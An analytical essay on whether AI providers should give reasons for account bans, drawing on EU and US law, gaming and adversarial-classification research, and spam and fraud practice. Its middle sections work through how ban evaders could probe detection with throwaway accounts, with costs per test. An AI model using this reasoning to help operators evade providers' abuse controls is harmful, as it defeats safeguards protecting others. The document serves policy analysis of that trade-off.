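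In a companion ruling, the court found that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account for his work. X had cited trade secrets and the protection of its platform to justify not disclosing more, but the court required a concrete justification and found X's too general. This is probably the closest precedent for AI users, because it concerns a classifier that wrongly flagged someone discussing a crime. But X publishes its users' posts and is clearly a platform, which made Article 17 easier to apply.

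The Hague District Court considered the risk of gaming in a case against the Dutch government in 2020. The government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different agencies and pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. It didn't have to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government also refused to disclose the risk model and the indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check.

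The court objected that neither the people affected nor the court itself could verify how SyRI worked, but it didn't order the government to publish the model. It relied on a human rights convention that binds governments, not companies, so the ruling doesn't directly apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The court's reasoning does suggest that a provider could keep its signals secret if it let independent people check them.

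None of these courts denied the risk of gaming, but they objected when companies or the government used it to justify withholding nearly everything. The people in these cases also claimed to be innocent and went to court under their own names. A court might give the risk of gaming more weight if a provider could show that the person asking had returned several times under false identities.

### Rules that delay or limit reasons

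European lawmakers have sometimes specified when secrecy should take priority over telling the user. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, authorities can order a host to remove terrorist material within an hour. The host normally has to tell the person who posted it, but the authority can forbid the host from doing so for up to six weeks if disclosure would endanger public security, for instance by damaging an investigation. It can extend the ban by another six weeks. The authority, not the company, decides whether a delay is necessary, and the host must still explain the removal once the ban ends.

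Similarly, Article 17 of the DSA doesn't apply when a company acts on an authority's Article 9 order to remove illegal content. The user is still owed an explanation, but Husovec notes that the order can delay or limit it. OpenAI reported receiving no such orders in 2024 or 2025, so this hasn't yet affected ChatGPT's users. When a provider bans someone on its own initiative and then contacts the police, Article 9 doesn't let it delay or limit the explanation. By contrast, rules against tipping off suspects can require a bank to stay silent after it files its own report.

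The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 addresses evasion more directly. It covers marketplaces, app stores and search engines that businesses depend on to reach consumers. These services must disclose the main parameters that determine how they rank businesses, which helps a hotel or shop understand why its ranking has fallen. But they don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

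Under that standard, a company can't withhold a parameter merely because somebody might exploit it. If lawmakers applied it to AI suspensions, a provider could probably withhold the trait it used to link a group's accounts, but would struggle to show that quoting a user's own request was almost certain to cause harm.

The regulation has an exception for repeat offenders. A marketplace that suspends a business must state the specific facts behind its decision, but it can close an account without doing so if it can demonstrate that the business repeatedly broke its terms. A law with the same exception for AI accounts would spare providers from explaining every ban to a group that kept coming back, but it would require them to have evidence of the earlier violations. Under such a law, Madbaron, whose ban OpenAI refused to reconsider, could at least have asked whether there were any earlier violations.

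The regulation doesn't normally protect people who buy access to an AI model, because the provider isn't connecting them with consumers. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, arguing that newer laws such as the DSA had largely replaced it. The DSA has no equivalent exception for repeat offenders.

### The United States

American companies generally don't have to tell users why they suspended them. A user can hold a company to its contract, but the contract may promise very little, as SpaceXSI's terms show. The First Amendment also limits what states can require, because it protects platforms' speech. Platforms have used it to challenge laws that would make them explain their decisions.

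In 2021 Florida passed a law requiring large social media platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" when they removed a post or banned an account. Each notice also had to explain how the platform found the content, including a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged it. The notices would therefore have covered the detection signal, which Article 17 largely leaves out.

A federal appeals court blocked the requirement in 2022, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and a platform could face damages of up to $100,000 for an explanation that a court considered not thorough enough. The judges thought the requirement would burden platforms so heavily that they might moderate less. They didn't base their ruling on whether the explanations would help people evade detection.

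Texas passed a milder law in 2021, the same year as Florida. It required platforms to tell users why they had removed a post and to let them appeal, but platforms could omit the notice if they knew the content was connected with an ongoing police investigation. Article 17 has no such exception. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law, partly because the platforms already gave users similar notices and appeals for much of their content.

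In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the two laws covered. It told them to determine whether the required explanations would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. The ruling leaves states some room to require explanations, though probably not ones as extensive as Florida wanted. A law that required an AI company only to identify the request behind a suspension would burden the company much less, especially if a reviewer had already read that request.

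American law requires more of lenders when they turn somebody down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants are entitled to the specific principal reasons, such as too much existing debt or too short a credit history. The regulation that implements the law expressly bars lenders from saying only that an applicant failed to meet their internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. A notice that an account "violated our policies" is about as uninformative as those answers.

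If the lender used a credit score from a credit reporting company, federal law also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors reveals something like a detection signal, as well as the applicant's conduct. The lender doesn't have to reveal its formula or how much each factor counted, so the applicant still can't calculate exactly what would have been enough for approval.

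Loan applicants can also misuse explanations, since someone told that their income was too low could claim a higher one next time. But the lender can ask for payslips, and many applicants can improve their chances only by doing what the lender wants, such as paying off debts. An AI provider gets no similar benefit from telling an evader which payment card exposed their accounts.

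## How much an explanation adds to what evaders can already learn

People who lose an account learn something from the ban even if the provider explains nothing. A group that runs thousands of accounts can also compare the ones it lost with the ones it kept. An explanation therefore helps evaders only if it contains something they couldn't easily have found out this way. How much it adds depends mostly on what the provider discloses and how easily evaders can experiment. Legal scholars have argued about this in general terms and computer scientists have built models of it, though none of them had AI account bans in mind.

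### When people can game a decision

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe how lenders, insurers and police forces need to know something they can't observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Bambauer and Zarsky call this the key characteristic. Decision-makers estimate it from proxies, which are observable things that tend to go with it. People game a decision when they change their behaviour to improve the estimate without changing the key characteristic. If an insurer rewards healthy habits, a customer who straps a fitness tracker to a dog is gaming the system, but one who takes up exercise isn't.

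Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish four ways of gaming a decision and illustrate three of them with drug couriers on American highways. Guidelines told police to look for drivers with a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags in the car, or an air freshener. A courier who learns this can take a different road (avoidance) or tidy the car and add some keys (altered conduct). A drug ring could also overwhelm the police by sending out cars that fit the description but carry no drugs (obfuscation). The fourth way, altered input, is supplying false information, as some people do on a tax return.

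American police have to explain the basis for every arrest and most stops, so criminals can learn from the explanations. But Bambauer and Zarsky also point out that a large drug operation knows more than innocent travellers do about where its drivers have run into trouble. AI bans create a similar imbalance. An operator that has lost 190 accounts can compare 190 cases, while log4j had only one.

Bambauer and Zarsky describe several countermoves besides withholding information. A decision-maker can collect more data, change its methods often, add some randomness, or rely on things that people can't easily alter. Police who have to explain their methods can still patrol bridges, which are hard to avoid, and use dogs, which can smell large quantities of some drugs however tidy the car is. Bambauer and Zarsky expect gaming to make most decisions less accurate, but they also value people having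 some control over how others judge them, and they don't say whether accuracy or control matters more.

*The Algorithm Game* thus explains why secrecy might help, without settling when it does. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a draft by the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, called it one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming but complained that it did not "delve deeply" into that question. In their finished article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers greatly exaggerate the danger. In their view, disclosure can't seriously increase harmful gaming unless it meets four conditions:

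1. The decision rests on weak proxies, meaning ones only loosely tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people are able to change.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost, both one at a time and in combination.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person any more deserving of a good result.

If any of these is missing, they say, policymakers should discount the argument for secrecy. Even if all four hold, the benefits of disclosure may still outweigh the harm.

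### The four conditions applied to a ban

Suppose a provider bans an account because its payment card matches that of a banned scam network. A shared card is a weak proxy for fraud, since families and small companies share cards too. But it may be very accurate at finding one network, as long as the network doesn't know about it. Cofone and Strandburg mention in a footnote that a gang's meeting place may be a reliable sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it and meets elsewhere. The card therefore meets the first condition in practice, even if it worked well while it was secret.

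The card also meets the other three conditions. The network can get new cards, they cost little compared with what a scam brings in, and changing them makes the network no less fraudulent. Cofone and Strandburg's own test therefore supports the provider's fear when the notice names the card.

The provider might instead quote the request that led to the ban, such as the security tester's request for a script that tries stolen passwords. The request is much closer to what the provider wants to prevent than a payment card is, although the provider can still misjudge it. Users can easily change what they ask for, but a user who stops asking for such scripts is complying with the rule, so the fourth condition fails. An evader might game the rule by asking for the same thing in different words, but would probably have suspected anyway that the request led to the ban. Cofone and Strandburg argue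 that when a feature is obviously relevant, telling people about it adds nothing, and only details of how it counts can increase gaming.

A ban based on a pattern over several weeks is harder to classify. Cofone and Strandburg think that complex systems are difficult to game because people would have to understand how a large number of features combine and then change several at once. They would often let a decision-maker list the features it uses if it kept their weights secret. A bank can do this fairly safely, because an applicant who knows that income and existing debts count can't change either much before the interview.

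This part of Cofone and Strandburg's argument is weaker for AI bans. Most of their examples concern individuals seeking a loan, a job or parole, who face one decision at a time. A network with a "Lead Generation" department can assign staff to the problem and try again every day. They also say that avoidance rarely works outside law enforcement, because people who want a loan have to submit to the lender's checks. An evader wants to use the model without being checked, and so is more like the drug courier than the borrower. A notice about one ban may also be more useful to an evader than a list of features, since it can identify the one feature that mattered.

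Their warning about motives does apply here. A company that relies on weak proxies has a reason to hide them, and the threat of gaming gives it what Cofone and Strandburg call a "convenient excuse" when it could use a stronger proxy instead. An employer who screened programmers by their marks in programming courses, rather than by the computer magazines they read, wouldn't have to keep the criterion secret and might get better-trained applicants by disclosing it. An AI provider could similarly give more weight to what an account does than to who pays for it. That won't always be possible, because some networks' individual requests look harmless and only the link between the accounts reveals them.

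### How much attackers learn from each attempt

Security experts say there is no security through obscurity, but American wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each is right. His model, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. This gives four types of case, shown here with account-ban examples that are not Swire's.

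| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: repeating a rule that the provider has already published | Open source: quoting a harmless request that a classifier misread, so that the user can expose the mistake |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: telling a scam network which trait linked its accounts | Information sharing: publishing a network's methods so that other companies can look for it |

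The provider and the wrongly banned user both count as defenders here, because both want the system to catch only abusers. A provider can't always tell whether a notice will help defenders or evaders. The same sentence about a payment card could help a family get a mistaken ban reversed and show a scam network what to change to avoid detection.

Swire then asked why computer security so often differs from military security. A hidden trap works well against soldiers who attack a base once, but less well against attackers who can come back every few minutes, because they'll find it and walk around it. In a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire wrote that computer security often involves many attacks, by attackers who learn from each one and communicate with each other. His examples are firewalls and mass-market software, which anyone can attack repeatedly.

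Large operators' accounts fit this description. They make many attempts, and some groups write instructions for their members, which shows that they share what they learn. The provider has the most influence over how much they learn from each attempt, which Swire labels L. Withholding the reason for a ban keeps L low, but an operator that learns a little from each of 5,000 accounts may still learn a great deal in total.

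Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) gives surveillance as a case where Swire thinks secrecy greatly helps the defender. People whose phones the police are tapping learn nothing about the tap from each call, so L stays close to zero however many calls they make. An AI provider that watches a suspicious account without acting has the same advantage, but gives up much of it when it bans the account, whatever it writes in the notice.

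Some evidence suggests that disclosure speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets when researchers had disclosed a software flaw in full rather than to a limited extent. Explaining a suspension is probably less dangerous, because an AI provider can change its detection system in one place, while a software flaw stays open on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. A suspension notice also goes to only one user at first.

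Swire added in a later paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, that a company's incentive to disclose also depends on how disclosure affects its competitive position. An AI provider might therefore keep its methods secret even where disclosing them would not harm security.

### Models of a rule that people try to beat

Computer scientists have modeled this contest mathematically, and their results depend heavily on what each side knows. In "Adversarial Classification" (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which spammers can change the words in a message but incur a penalty for each change. The filter's owner first trains it as if spammers won't react. The spammer then gets each message through with the set of changes that carries the lowest total penalty, and the owner predicts those changes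 and adjusts the filter. In tests on email, the adjusted filter did much better than an ordinary one.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works and that the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs. They showed that an owner who plans for a fully informed spammer can recover much of the accuracy lost to evasion. Their result doesn't show how much secrecy helps, because an explanation would tell the spammer in their model nothing new.

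Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped the assumption of full knowledge in "Adversarial Learning" (2005). Their attacker can't see the filter but can test whether it blocks a message, and starts with one blocked message and one that gets through. The attacker only needs to find a message that gets through and differs only slightly from the one they want to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

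Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which score each feature of a message, add up the scores, and block the message if the total is over a threshold. They proved that the attacker can succeed with a number of tests that stays manageable as the number of features grows. When each feature is either present or absent and the attacker minds every change equally, the attacker makes at most twice as many changes as necessary.

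A ban without an explanation is the same kind of yes-or-no answer. If Lowd and Meek's result applied directly, withholding reasons would slow evaders down but wouldn't stop them. However, their attacker could test a filter that never changed, with no penalty for each attempt. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes what *Gaming Security by Obscurity* calls "unhindered probing", which an AI provider can do a lot to hinder.

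#### When honest people also react to the rule

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification, a model in which the people who react to a rule aren't necessarily abusers. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, explain it with a bank that approves or refuses loans. The bank announces its rule *f*, and each applicant then decides whether to change their features from *x* to *u*. Approval counts as +1, refusal counts as −1, and the change costs *c*(*x*, *u*), so applicants choose the *u* that maximizes *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*). Since approval is worth 2 more than refusal, no applicant makes a change that costs more than 2. The bank wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has reacted.

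Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants who score 60 or more will repay their loans, and that anyone would find it worthwhile to raise their score by up to 10 points to get one. If the bank sets its threshold at 60, people who score 50 will cheat to reach it. If it sets the threshold at 70, everyone from 60 to 70 raises their score to 70 and gets a loan, while people below 60 can't reach it. The bank then makes no mistakes even though its rule is public, but many honest applicants have to improve a score that was already good enough.

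Hardt and colleagues argued that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because a rule can leak or outsiders can infer it from results. Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the bank uses such a rule but keeps it secret, so that applicants have to guess it from other people's results. They call the resulting change in the bank's error rate the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is hidden − error rate when it is public

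If applicants in the example guess that the threshold is 67, those from 60 to 67 raise their scores to 67, and those between 67 and 70 do nothing. The bank refuses both groups. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guessed rule differs from the real one for only 3% of people, but the bank wrongly refuses 10%. It wrongly refused none of them before, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points.

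Ghalme and colleagues also proved a condition under which secrecy must make the bank's decisions worse. It holds when the share of people whose result depends on whether the rule is public is more than twice the public rule's error rate. The public rule must then be right about most of these people. The hidden rule is wrong about everyone in this group whom the public rule gets right, so it makes more errors overall. When the condition doesn't hold, secrecy can improve the bank's decisions.

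The study tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending website, by simulating how applicants would react. When each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results, it still raised the rate by about 4 points. In one simulated case, a woman would have received a loan if she had left her details alone. The website had refused all but one of the people she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused. Reverse engineers who give up permitted work after a vague "cyber abuse" warning make a similar mistake.

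But the bank had chosen a rule designed to work even when applicants knew it. A provider that relies on a shared payment card hasn't done that, so it can't assume its system would work as well after disclosure as the bank's did. The applicants in the simulation also wanted to satisfy the rule, not run a scam, and the bank wanted the qualified ones to succeed.

#### When everyone on the other side is an attacker

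Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a contest in which the defender faces only attackers. The attackers make tiny changes to a picture to try to get image-recognition software to mislabel it, for example as a cat instead of a dog. They prepare these changes on a practice model of their own. The defender chooses either an ordinary model or one trained to resist such changes, and the attacker chooses between the same two types for the practice model. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their practice model was the same type as the defender's model.

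Fenaux and colleagues then compared defenders who reveal which type of model they use with defenders who don't. They ran 18 comparisons, using each attack on two collections of images. In 11, revealing the type made the software wrong more often, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. In the other seven, it made no difference.

Secrecy helps a defender by making its choice of model unpredictable. In one comparison, a defender that announced it was using the resistant model got 36.41% of the images wrong. When it kept its choice secret and used the ordinary model about a fifth of the time, the attacker couldn't be sure which model to prepare for, and the error rate fell to 36.07%. When the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 percentage points on one collection of images and not at all on the other.

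These effects are small, but the defender revealed only one of two options and nothing about how the defence worked, and the attacker had a single attempt. Fenaux and colleagues left out attackers who try repeatedly, reasoning that a defender can limit the number of attempts. A suspension notice can reveal much more, and the person who receives it may have thousands of attempts.

The model's assumptions also guaranteed that transparency would either hurt the defender or make no difference, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and a defender who reveals its choice can no longer randomize between its two models. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy can hurt the bank because it loses money when a good applicant guesses wrong. An AI provider bans both evaders and legitimate users, so neither result is enough to decide what it should tell them.

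### The price of finding out

A simple example shows how much an explanation helps an evader. Suppose one of 16 features of an account caused a ban, and all 16 look equally likely to the evader. The evader can test a theory with another account, but each test uses up that account and shows only whether the provider bans it too.

Each yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of possibilities, so the operator needs four tests to narrow 16 features to one (2⁴ = 16). If the features fall into four equal categories and the notice names the right category, four possibilities are left and the operator needs two tests. If the notice names the feature itself, the operator needs no tests.

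The table multiplies these numbers by the price of an account, using two invented prices. The lower price is for an account that needs only an email address. The higher is for an account whose holder has to prove their identity, so each test also uses up a new identity.

| What the notice discloses | Possible causes left | Tests needed | Cost at $3 an account | Cost at $500 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
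| Only the ban | 16 | 4 | $12 | $2,000 |
| One of four categories | 4 | 2 | $6 | $1,000 |
| The exact feature | 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

At $3 an account, withholding the reason costs the operator $12, the price of four accounts. A scam network that defrauds hundreds of people a month would hardly notice that expense. Four accounts are less than a thousandth of the number that Anthropic linked to Moonshot. Even the person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts had enough for several rounds of testing.

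At $500 an account, the operator has to pay $2,000 and would have to pay it again whenever the provider changed its detection method. Fifty operators working separately would spend $100,000 in total. If one of them shared what it learned with the others, the total could fall to $2,000, so secrecy is also more useful against operators who don't share what they learn.

Verified identity makes secrecy more valuable but also less necessary, because an operator who can't get a new identity can't come back, however well they understand the ban. Honest users normally have one identity and one account, so they can't run tests, and a mistaken ban may shut them out for good. In the cheap case, secrecy costs the operator $12 and denies the wrongly banned user the chance to answer the accusation. That makes secrecy hard to justify unless the provider has another reason for it, such as an investigation.

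### When the cause is harder to find

Real operators seldom consider every cause equally likely, and an explanation adds less when the cause is more obvious. An operator whose account sends phishing emails all day will suspect the emails before the payment card. Suppose the operator gives one feature a 50% chance of having caused the ban and divides the rest equally among the other 15. The operator tests the main suspect first and can stop there half the time, so the average falls from four tests to about three.

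Operators may not need to find the cause, because they can replace everything they think might matter and start again. Lowd and Meek's attacker similarly looked for a message that got through the filter without reconstructing it. The operator of the banned virology platform seems to have returned within days by getting new accounts. In such cases an explanation saves the operator only the expense of changing the other 15 features. That could be a few dollars, or much more if the operator has to rebuild a fraud that took months to set up.

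#### Several triggers

Muffett wrote that abuse detection usually combines many signals. If two of the 16 features caused the ban together, there are 120 possible pairs and the operator needs at least seven tests. With three features, there are 560 combinations and the minimum is ten tests. If any combination could be responsible, the minimum is 16 tests, which cost $48 at the lower price and $8,000 at the higher one.

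Secrecy and partial explanations are therefore both more useful to a provider with a complex system. If the notice names one feature of a pair, 15 candidates remain for the other, and the operator still needs four tests, down from seven. But if either feature alone can trigger a ban, an honest user who corrects only the one in the notice may be banned again for the other.

#### Noisy decisions

In the example, the provider always bans an account with the offending feature and never bans one without it. In reality, a classifier may miss the feature, or a different rule may catch the test account. If one result in ten is misleading, each test yields about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, and the operator needs about eight tests on average. If one in four is misleading, the operator needs about 21 tests, which raises the cost to $63 at the lower price and $10,500 at the higher one.

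An explanation then saves the operator more work, because it replaces 21 unreliable tests instead of four reliable ones. A provider could add noise on purpose, one of the countermoves Bambauer and Zarsky list, but it would have to ban some innocent people at random or let some abusers carry on. Most providers would rather do neither, and they couldn't give an honest user banned at random a truthful reason that made sense.

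#### Delayed bans

Testing takes time as well as money. If the provider bans an account three weeks after the offending behaviour, an operator who runs four tests one after another waits 12 weeks for the answer. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait. The operator will also have done many other things with the account in those three weeks, and if these raise the number of possible causes from 16 to 64, the operator needs six tests instead of four.

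Delaying the response keeps L low, as a phone tap does, because people can't learn from a response they haven't yet received. But the abuser keeps the account in the meantime, which may be tolerable if they are sending spam but hardly if they are planning an attack.

A detailed notice can undo the effect of a delay. The invented notice to the security tester begins "On 3 November you asked for a script", and the date alone would let an operator rule out everything the account did on other days. But the tester needs the date to find the right conversation and show which client had agreed to the test.

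## Evidence from spam filtering and fraud detection

Spammers can experiment far more cheaply than an evader who uses up an AI account with every test, because sending another email costs almost nothing. Email providers still give rejected senders quite specific reasons. Search engines, card processors and banks also explain some of their decisions to the people they block, and each keeps something different secret. The evidence that these choices work is mostly the opinion of the companies that made them, but researchers have measured the effect of notifying the owners of hacked websites.

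### Reasons for rejected email

When a mail server refuses a message, it sends back a numeric code and a short text. A code beginning with 4 means the sender can try again later, and one beginning with 5 means the refusal is final. Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* lists the wording of Gmail's refusals so that senders can work out what went wrong. In one of them, quoted in EmailKarma's *Gmail updates sender requirements and bounce codes*, Gmail tells senders that it is slowing down their mail because it is unauthenticated and that they need SPF, a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, or DKIM, a digital signature. Both help prove that a message comes from the stated domain.

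Spammers get the same explanation as everyone else. Google also publishes its rules in advance, including extra rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. According to DMARCguard's *Google Yahoo DMARC requirements*, senders have had to keep their spam rate below 0.3% since February 2024. The spam rate is the share of messages that recipients report as spam, so a company that sends 10,000 messages must get fewer than 30 reports. Senders who prove they control a domain can see their own rate in Google's Postmaster Tools dashboard.

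Google tells bulk senders to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%. No AI provider discussed here promises to put a threshold like this in a suspension notice. Google can safely publish the limit because the easiest way to stay under it is to send mail that people want. It can also safely publish its authentication requirement, because a spammer who authenticates every message lets Gmail identify which domain to block.

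Google is less open about how its filter judges what a message contains. When Gmail puts a message in the recipient's spam folder, the sender gets no rejection code. Until November 2025, Gmail also sent much of the mail that broke its technical rules to spam. It has since begun rejecting more of that mail outright, and Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) describes the earlier enforcement as "piecemeal and selective". Honest senders whose mail is now rejected don't reach even the spam folder, but they do find out that their message failed. Spammers gain less from the change because they could always send a message to their own Gmail account and see where it landed.

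Google says in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* that its error codes help bulk senders identify the problem. This is Google's own claim, but a company that forgot to set up DKIM would fix the mistake more easily if told that DKIM was missing.

### Trap addresses

Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, publishes blocklists that mail servers use to decide whose mail to refuse. Among other methods, it uses spamtraps, which are email addresses that exist only to catch senders who add people to their mailing lists without permission. Nobody has ever used a good trap for ordinary mail or signed it up for a newsletter, so a sender who writes to it probably didn't ask for permission.

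A sender can email a spam trap by mistake, for instance when a customer mistypes their address at checkout and the shop sends the receipt there. In *Problems seen in transactional messages*, Spamhaus says it doesn't list a sender over one-off messages like this to a few traps, but looks for mail that persists over time.

Spamhaus tells listed senders the general problem but not which spamtrap addresses caught them. Suppose a company mails 100,000 addresses, including ten spamtraps and 5,000 addresses of people who never agreed to it. If Spamhaus named the ten traps, the company could delete them and keep mailing the 5,000 people. Spamhaus' *Spamtraps* (2022) describes removing only the traps as treating the symptom, not the underlying problem. MailChannels' *Fifty questions for Spamhaus with our answers*, which gives an outside firm's view, adds that if Spamhaus revealed how many trap hits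 lead to a listing, spammers could stay just below that number.

Spamhaus has seen senders do something like this. Its FAQ says spammers have got better at "listwashing", which means removing the addresses of people who report spam and continuing to mail everyone else. This is an observation by anti-spam professionals of what spammers have done, not a measurement.

Other senders ignore specific information even when they have it. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus Speaks* (2013) discusses three Spamhaus case studies of mail to spam traps, part of a series of listings that had affected large retailers. In all three cases, the traps had refused the mail, so each sender's server should have recorded which address was bad, but the senders kept writing to those addresses. Three cases chosen by Spamhaus can't show how common this is, but they suggest that careless senders may neither comply nor evade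 after a specific notice, because nobody reads it.

Keeping the traps secret does fairly little harm to honest senders, because they can fix the problem without knowing the addresses. They can ask everyone on their list to confirm that they want the mail and drop those who don't reply. But a sender that Spamhaus listed by mistake may have to prove that its whole list is clean, when a single address would have explained the listing.

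### Google's notices to penalised websites

Google removes websites from its search results, or lowers their ranking, if they try to deceive its software. A common trick is hidden text, which visitors can't see but search engines can read. In the mid-2000s Google began telling some owners that it had penalised their sites. *Alerting site owners to problems*, by Matt Cutts of Google's webspam team, described a pilot in which Google had sent fewer than 100 emails.

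The sample email he published was addressed to an Australian seller of chefs' uniforms. It said that Google had removed some of the site's pages for at least 30 days, linked to the guidelines, quoted the hidden text in full, and invited the owner to fix the page and ask to be included again. The email thus disclosed the action, the rule and the conduct, but not how Google found the text.

Google intended the pilot for sites with good content whose owners might not know what their consultants or software were doing. One belonged to a sewing shop that had apparently bought a program that filled the site with gibberish pages.

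In *Notifying webmasters of penalties*, a 2006 post, Cutts used two examples to explain how Google chose whom to warn. Google wanted to warn a small hotel in Bath that had hidden text at the bottom of its page. Another site had thousands of pages of nonsense about taxes and showed search engines one page and visitors another. Cutts didn't want to warn its owner, because the owner would "start over and try to be sneakier next time".

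Cutts was mainly trying to hide the penalty itself, not the reason for it. A spammer with hundreds of sites may not notice at once that Google has stopped showing some of them. Google also made its silence hard to interpret. Cutts told a reader that a site that had received no message might still have a penalty. An AI provider can't hide a ban this way, but it could hide less noticeable measures, such as extra checks on an account's requests.

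Readers of the earlier post disagreed about whether spammers would exploit the notices, though both sides were guessing. Alan Perkins predicted that spammers would build networks of test sites just to learn which tricks set off a penalty. They might even automate reading each notice, correcting the page and applying for readmission. PhilC replied that this would take too long to be worthwhile, that Google would miss many of the test sites, and that the notices would probably cover only tricks that every professional already knew. His last point resembles Cofone and Strandburg's argument that disclosing an obviously relevant feature adds little.

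#### Whether the notices worked

Cutts called the email experiment "very successful" but gave no figures. Cutts's *Communication in other languages* later described one success. Google had written to the Dutch newspaper Trouw in Dutch and identified the page at fault and the hidden text on it. The newspaper removed the text, and Google restored the site.

Google also notified owners whose sites had been hacked. In *How Google handles hacked sites*, Cutts gave the example of talkorigins.org, to which somebody had added hidden pornographic words and links. In "Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?" (2012), Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore tested the effect of notices on websites that people had reported for spreading malicious software. Of the sites covered by a detailed notice, 62% were clean within 16 days, compared with 45% of those for which no notice was sent. Notices with only a minimal description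 worked about as well as no notice.

In "Remedying Web Hijacking" (2016), Frank Li and colleagues, some of them at Google, tracked 760,935 cases of hijacked websites. When Google contacted the owner directly, the site was over 50% more likely to be cleaned up, and infections were at least 62% shorter. The owners Google could reach may already have been more attentive, so the notices may not explain the whole difference. More than 12% of the sites were hacked again within 30 days, because many owners had removed the symptoms without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

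These two studies are the best evidence in this field that specific reasons help people fix a problem. Vasek and Moore's is especially useful because it compares detailed notices with vague ones. But most owners of hacked sites want the attacker gone as much as Google does, so the results apply best to AI users whose accounts somebody else has taken over and to developers who don't know that a customer is misusing the model. The studies don't show how a spammer would use the same details.

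#### How the notices changed

Scammers imitated detailed notices, a problem that nobody in the early debate seems to have expected. In May 2007, they were sending German website owners fake Google penalty emails. Google's *About those fake penalty notification emails* (2007) announced a pause in the real ones. According to Search Engine Land's *Google To Resume Webmaster Penalty Email Notifications*, the fakes were meant to frighten owners and send them viruses. Google moved its notices to a message centre that owners reached by signing in, then resumed the emails as well because not every owner had registered. AI providers face a similar choice between email and messages inside the account. Messages inside the account are harder to fake, but a banned user can read them only if the provider still lets them sign in.

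Search Engine Roundtable (2012) reported Cutts's explanation that Google sent a notice when an employee had reviewed a site by hand and penalised it. Owners whose sites had dropped because of the ranking software got no message. This division is convenient because a reviewer has a finding to pass on, while a ranking combines many factors. An AI provider that did the same would give no explanation to users banned by software alone, who may need one most because nobody has checked their cases.

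In July of that year, Google also began warning owners about suspicious links to their sites even when no penalty would follow. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sends Out New Batch Of Unnatural Link Notifications* (2012) pointed out that the messages didn't make clear whether Google had penalized the site, which worried the recipients.

Google then made its notices more specific. In *Updated messages for manual webspam actions*, Cutts mentioned a site where a single page had been penalized. The message had warned the owner only that some of the site's content had been defaced. Some of the affected sites had millions of pages. Google's later "manual actions" report lists the type of violation and examples of affected pages. The examples may be incomplete, so an owner has to understand the rule and apply it to the rest of the site.

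Google seems to have become more willing to communicate with spammers. In 2015 it publicly warned repeat offenders that it might make their penalties harder to lift. Search Engine Roundtable's *Former Googler* (2015) describes this as surprising, because Google had historically spent no time communicating with serious spammers. The warning described a consequence without revealing anything about detection.

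### Declined card payments

When someone pays by card online, either the bank that issued the card or the company that processes the payment for the shop can refuse it. Stripe, one such processor, sends the shop a code with the reason. In its list of decline codes, Stripe also advises shops on what to tell the customer, depending on the reason.

| What the code tells the shop | What Stripe advises for the customer |
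|---|---|
| The card has expired | Use another card |
| The security code is wrong | Try again with the correct code |
| Someone has reported the card lost or stolen | Present it as a generic decline |
| Stripe suspects fraud | Present it as a generic decline |
| The payment matches an entry on the shop's own block list | Present it as a generic decline |

A generic decline can hide suspicion because it also has innocent causes. Stripe also uses the generic code when a bank gives no reason. A thief who sees it can't be sure that the owner has reported the card, just as a website owner in 2006 couldn't be sure what Google's silence meant.

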